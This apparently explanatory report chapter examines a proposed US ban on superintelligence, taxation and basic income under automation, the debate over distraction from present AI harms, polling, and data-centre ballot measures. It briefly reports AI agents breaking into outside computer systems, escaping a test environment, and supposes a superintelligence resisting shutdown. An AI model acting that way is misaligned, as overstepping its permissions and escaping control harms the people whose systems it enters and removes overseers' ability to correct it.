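The sponsors base their case on the events of the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and other companies broke into outside computer systems, and on the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. A company that stops alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so such a promise is least reliable when the models become that dangerous. A law would bind competitors too. Casar added that no other industry regulates itself according to its own tolerance for risk.

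Some employees of the companies agree with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Both know the technology well, but a few endorsements do not show what most of their colleagues think.

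ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called the ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Casar wants medical breakthroughs too, and says the bill would not pause all AI. They disagree about how capable AI must be to produce them. A ban on superintelligence would do patients little harm if systems below the human level can find most of the new drugs, but it might lead to a great many deaths if only a superintelligence could find a treatment for ageing.

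Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats delay and a permanent ban very differently. In his model, waiting some years for safety research can be worthwhile at a starting risk of 20 per cent. Never launching makes sense only if the risk stays above 97 per cent, assuming that only people alive now count and that his optimistic view of the medicine superintelligence would bring is right. By that standard, the Future of Life Institute's prohibition, which has conditions for ending it, is easier to defend than a permanent one. The difference may be small in practice, since Congress can also repeal a ban it calls permanent.

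Other critics accept the danger but distrust the remedy. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece from a conservative outlet, asks whether a government that runs the loss-making Postal Service could oversee frontier AI, and admits that the comparison proves little. Its better objection is that a cabinet department with power over every advanced model would become political. The head of the department would serve at the president's pleasure, and a president who could approve his allies' models and destroy his opponents' would have much of the power that Davidson and colleagues fear in *AI-Enabled Coups*. It is just as possible that a department under Trump would not enforce the ban. He told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. An independent commission whose members a president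 could not easily dismiss would reduce both risks.

Even some campaigners for AI safety have not endorsed the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Others, including people in the technology industry, told Casar that they opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable if a rival is close behind, because a pause might let the rival take the lead. If the leading country is well ahead, it can stop for a while without losing its lead, and its offer to do so may make an agreement easier to reach.

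### Who must comply, and when?

If a company trained a very capable model, used it for six months to write its own software, and then sold it to a recruitment agency, the EU's employment rules would not apply until somebody offered the model for recruitment. But Sanders and Casar's bill could make everyone involved criminally liable while the model was still being trained.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Who must comply | When it applies | Enforcement |
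|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for AI at work | use in hiring or managing people | software makers and employers | before sale and during use | fines |
| Hawley and Warner's layoff reports | job changes caused by AI | large companies | after the changes | reports to the Department of Labor |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | large training runs and dangerous research | states and their developers | before and during development | chip tracking and inspection |
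| Sanders and Casar's bill | superintelligence or a precursor trait | anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys it | from development onwards | prison, dissolution, destruction of the system |

The EU's rules for AI in employment are also preventive. Like the safety rules for lifts or toys, they require the maker to comply before selling the product. But if they fail, the damage can be addressed. When recruitment software turns out to be biased, a regulator can withdraw it, courts can award damages and legislators can rewrite the rule. Sponsors of a ban on superintelligence think that if their rule fails, nobody may be left in a position to rewrite it. If they are right, it makes sense to accept a ban that also forbids many harmless systems, but otherwise the ban sacrifices useful technology for nothing.

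The EU's AI Act regulates AI models as well as their use in employment. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, regardless of its use. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. A single law can therefore regulate both uses and capabilities, although the EU requires developers to manage the risk and does not forbid them to build superintelligence.

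### Income without wages

If ordinary AI made most labour cheap, neither a fair dismissal procedure nor a ban on superintelligence would replace workers' lost income. Governments would need a way to share the income from machines, and their present taxes are badly suited to it. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in well over four fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. In 2020 Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. An employer could therefore save tax by replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive.

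In the fully automated economy from the discussion of wages, a tax on capital owners' income would raise more after automation than the same tax on wages. The economy began with 100 workers, each earning 0.5, and owners who received 50 in total. After machines arrived and investment caught up, output was 400, of which workers still received 50 and owners received 350. A 30 per cent tax on wages raises 15 both before and after the change, while the same tax on the owners' income raises 15 before and 105 after. Divided equally among the workers, 105 would give each 1.05, more than twice her wage, and she would still get most of it if her wage fell to nothing.

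A tax on capital also reduces investment. In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, a 30 per cent tax would cut the return on capital after depreciation from 40 to 28 per cent, and yearly growth from 18 to 12 per cent. An economy growing by 12 per cent a year could afford generous payments, but someone who valued faster growth, perhaps because it might bring better medicine, would consider the slower growth a serious loss.

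A tax on computing, charged by the chip-hour or by the amount of AI that customers use, is easier to aim at machines than a general tax on capital. It is also cruder, because it falls equally on a program that searches for new antibiotics and one that replaces a clerk. A company can send its work to a data centre in another country almost instantly, so a government would do better to tax its residents' use of AI than the chips on its soil. Taxing use would also help countries without AI companies, whose workers could lose customers to foreign machines while the profits went abroad.

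Public ownership avoids some of these difficulties. Fortune reports that in June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, and proposed financing it with a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Alaska has had a similar fund since 1976. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

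An AI fund would grow with the profits of the companies it invested in, so collapsing wages would not hurt it and might help it. But it might own the wrong companies. Competition could push down the price of AI models until their developers made little money, while the owners of chips, power stations and land grew rich. Growiec and colleagues expect something like this because they think hardware will be scarcer than software. A fund that held a small stake in every large company would be safer than one limited to the AI leaders of 2026.

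Basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, is a way to spend this money, so it still needs a source of funding. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's GDP. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would fail when wages disappeared and people needed it most, but one funded by taxes on capital or computing could continue.

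The best American trial of basic income, partly funded by Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. On average, they worked about an hour a week less than a comparison group. Critics of basic income see that as a drawback because today's economy needs the recipients' work, but the reduction would hardly matter under full automation. The trial cannot show what would happen if everyone received the money and nobody needed to work, since its participants lived among people with jobs.

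### Why redistribution cannot restrain a machine

All these policies depend on someone being able to make a machine's owner pay. A tax office can collect from a company because a court can freeze its accounts and eventually send officers to its door. A superintelligence that had escaped its owner's control would have no reason to pay, and if it could resist being switched off, it could also resist tax collection. Even a perfectly fair basic income would not change what the machine was trying to do or prevent a country from losing control of it.

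Taxes and public ownership can have some effect before that point. A very high tax on computing would slow development, and treaty inspectors could also use the register of chips needed to collect the tax. A public fund with enough voting shares could require a company's directors to stop training a dangerous model, though by then the directors might not be able to control it.

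## Does talk of superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

A legislature that spends its autumn debating a ban on superintelligence has less time to address hiring software that rejects older applicants. Some researchers think that such trade-offs already happen and that AI companies benefit from them.

### What the critics claim

Critics argue that people can attend to only so many problems at once, that talk of superintelligence takes attention from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, and that AI companies profit from the shift. Some of these claims could be true without the others, since companies could profit from such talk even if it distracted nobody.

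The development and use of AI already harm people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. In Kenya, outsourced workers earned less than $2 an hour reading descriptions of murder and child abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for its chatbot.

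The criticism that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made a version of it in *Nature* in 2016. It became common in 2023, after leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender responded in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the real harm AI causes. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

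In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the ideals of seven overlapping movements drive much of the research on AGI. The acronym covers these movements, which range from transhumanism to longtermism, and many of their followers hope that technology will carry humanity far beyond its present limits. Gebru and Torres trace the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people who long for AGI and the people who fear it share many assumptions, and that both neglect the workers whom AGI projects exploit and the power those projects concentrate. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should build systems for defined purposes instead.

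The history explains at most why some people find the idea of superintelligence attractive. It can't show that a superintelligent machine is impossible or would be safe. The point about testing is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The trouble researchers have had measuring general intelligence also supports it.

### Is superintelligence a sales pitch?

A recent column in the technology publication ITWeb makes the claim about profit. The columnist argues that if superintelligence is inevitable, questions about cost and evidence sound like resistance to progress. Firms that promise extraordinary machines can also present themselves as the only people who know how to govern them. When an AI agent "goes rogue", the columnist argues, attention shifts to the machine from the people who gave it its permissions. The columnist adds that companies first asked for money because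 AI would bring abundance, and now ask for more because it is dangerous.

The columnist's main fear is regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable AI models. If a licence cost $5 million in tests and paperwork, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

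But the theory did not begin as advertising, since Good and Bostrom had no AI models to sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building them. The warnings have also been bad publicity among the general public. In a September 2026 poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Sanders and Casar's bill, which takes the warnings at face value, could dissolve those companies. The warnings may work better on investors, who will pay more for a firm that might build superintelligence than for one that sells office software.

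A claim can be true even if the company making it profits from it. Smoke alarm makers, for example, profit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. But the profit motive is a good reason to discount what AI companies report about their own models, and to give outside investigators such as METR more access.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first two experiments had 3,000 participants each, and the third had 4,800. All were American except for 1,500 British participants in the second.

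Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

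Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. If the charge is right, the group that read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted *P* |
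|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the *P* values upwards.

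Six of the seven differences are rises, where the charge predicts falls, and the only clearly significant difference is one of the rises. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but they didn't lower concern about anything else. In every group of the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

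The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how much immediate harms would matter, which barely missed the threshold after adjustment. It didn't recur in the larger third experiment, and an estimate from the published figures makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. But the second experiment, unlike the third, included British participants and had each person rate only one randomly chosen harm of each kind rather than all of them. A small effect in some groups remains possible.

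The bigger limitation is that participants didn't have to prioritize. They could give both extinction and biased software a nine out of ten, whereas an editor with one front page has to choose. Participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes is suitably modest in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

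### Legislators, donors and newspapers

Most critics worry more about institutions than about individual readers. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, for example, argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that considers their argument alongside Hoes and Gilardi's results, concludes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention remain open questions. Nobody seems to have tested any of these effects well, but there is some evidence.

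The history of the EU's AI Act is evidence against the claim that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, already covered AI in hiring and management. Legislators added duties for the most powerful general models after ChatGPT appeared, and the final law kept the employment rules. Those rules have since been long delayed, but the Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards and the burden on business, not to a need to concentrate on superintelligence. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed both discrimination and dangerous models, and President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office.

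Britain offers better evidence for the critics. When the government held a summit on the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most. In 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute's new priorities included crime and weapons as well as loss of control, so talk of superintelligence can't fully explain the change. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, members of the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

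The effect on research funding is harder to judge, because it depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. In November 2023, when talk of extinction was near its height, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, including workers' rights. The largest private funder of research on catastrophic AI risk also pays for malaria prevention, so if it lost interest in superintelligence, the money might go to bed nets rather than studies of biased software. Talk of superintelligence more plausibly diverts researchers' time, since a doctoral student who spends five years studying how to control a superintelligence can't spend those years studying the harms of face recognition.

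Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often drew on existential themes. That alone doesn't show that other stories disappeared. If a newspaper went from ten articles on AI a month, six of them about present harms, to 100, with 30 about present harms, the share about present harms would fall from 60 to 30 per cent, but readers would see five times as many such articles. Superintelligence has crowded them out only if the newspaper would otherwise have printed more of them, and a count of headlines can't establish that.

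### Shared remedies and rival ones

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people should generally doubt claims that one concern about AI displaces another. Some remedies address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. An auditor with access to a model can check whether it treats applicants unfairly and whether it deceives its testers. A duty to report incidents would cover both a wrongful arrest and an agent that broke out of its test environment. The ITWeb columnist, who is sceptical of superintelligence, asks for independent testing, incident reports and penalties for preventable failures, and many people who fear extinction want the same.

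Present failures of control provide evidence about future ones. The Hugging Face attack was also an ordinary harm to a company, so even people who don't believe in superintelligence have reason to want a full investigation.

Legal liability would address present harms better than the risk of extinction. Making companies pay for the damage their systems do would deter them from carelessly releasing hiring software and AI agents. Unless courts also punished companies for near misses, it would add little deterrence against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

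The aims conflict more sharply when a remedy uses scarce resources. An audit team with 100 days has to divide them between testing for discrimination and testing for deception. The aims can also conflict over openness. If a company publishes a model's full code and numerical weights, independent researchers can examine it for bias, but nobody can recall it if it later proves dangerous.

People also disagree about whether to improve a technology or stop it. A writer in the online magazine Persuasion wants experts to test and approve powerful AI under government standards, but opposes a treaty against superintelligence and fears that talk of doom will drown out sober discussion. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everybody would not be reassured by a standard that made it slightly fairer. But some people concerned with present harms also want to stop a technology rather than improve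 it. More accurate face recognition would lead to fewer arrests like Williams's but would also make mass surveillance more effective, so some campaigners want to ban it. Gebru and Torres reject the extinction argument, but agree with its defenders that companies should not be trying to build AGI.

### What Americans told pollsters

Polls provide another check on the charge, if readers consider who ran them and how. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. The institute published its own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three days before its statement calling for a prohibition. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation. Pew Research Center (2026), Annenberg Public Policy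 Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) come from pollsters that don't campaign on AI. Quinnipiac released a second poll under the same title on 30 September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a newer survey of 1,000 registered voters, which Bryson Gillette published under its own name.

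| Date | Question | Answer | Commissioned or published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept.–Oct. 2025 | how to develop AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" | 64%: never, or only once it is safe and controllable | Future of Life Institute |
| Sept. 2026 | companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose | Bryson Gillette |
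| Sept. 2026 | concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| June 2026 | whether over the next 20 years AI "will lead to" more or fewer jobs | 71% fewer, 5% more | Pew Research Center |
| June–July 2026 | whether government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI | 68% too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
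| Sept. 2026 | making AI companies "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| June 2026 | a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful AI systems | 86% want one | AI Policy Institute |

The 64 per cent in the first row combines two opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, reports that 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 per cent would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The total is reasonable support for the institute's conditional prohibition, but less than a third of the public backed a permanent ban like Sanders and Casar's. Before answering, respondents read that many AI researchers expected superhuman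 AI to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks. That may have worried some of them, although few said they believed it.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

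These surveys show little sign that fear of superintelligence has replaced other worries. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent. In the same period, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book and the Future of Life Institute launched its statement. Concern about jobs might have risen even faster without the book and the statement. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

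Worries about extinction and mass unemployment seem to go together. In the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent of the people who knew most about current AI considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who knew least. Similarly, 67 per cent of the better-informed group considered mass unemployment a good reason not to build expert-level AI, compared with 53 per cent of the least informed.

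Quinnipiac also asked Americans to choose between two concerns, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not require. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

The threat of extinction from AI can hardly have taken over the public's attention, because few of the voters who believe in it rank AI among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. The poll predates the Hugging Face attack, so AI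 may matter more to voters now.

Some campaigners have drawn a practical lesson from this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships and mental health. If groups worried about superintelligence follow this advice, they will draw more attention to present harms, the opposite of what the critics fear.

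### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they chose the more restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

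The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware reports her call in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, but cautions that opposition to data centres comes largely from concern about electricity bills, noise and other local effects. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) adds concerns about water, land and strain on local power grids.

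The measures fit that explanation. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Such a ban would keep out a site that stores films for a streaming service as well as one that trains frontier models, and a company could still build either in the next county. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development, whether a data centre or a factory, that covers more than 50 acres or exceeds set limits on electricity or water. Perry, Ohio, only required developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Someone looking forward to superintelligence could have voted for any of these measures because she didn't want the building near her house.

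The places that voted were not typical of the country either. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, a hub of the industry, and communities where nobody minded data centres had little reason to hold a vote. The results for candidates are even harder to interpret. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that candidates' defeats can't be directly attributed to data centres, because voters' views on them are tied to wider worries about the cost of living.

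Fear of AI may still have contributed to opposition to data centres. In March 2026 Quinnipiac found that 65 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise, but the poll offered only these three reasons, so it can't show how many people had job losses or superintelligence in mind.

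The votes are better evidence that present harms can win political attention even after a summer of alarming news about rogue agents. But electricity bills affect nearly every household, while a biased hiring program or a false match by face-recognition software affects scattered people who may never learn what happened. So success against data centres doesn't show that the harms Gebru and other critics emphasise get enough attention.

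OpenAI responded to the results on 5 November by promising to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centres. If opposition fades where companies keep such promises, it was probably about bills. If it persists where a data centre is quiet and raises nobody's costs, that would strengthen the case that voters object to AI itself.
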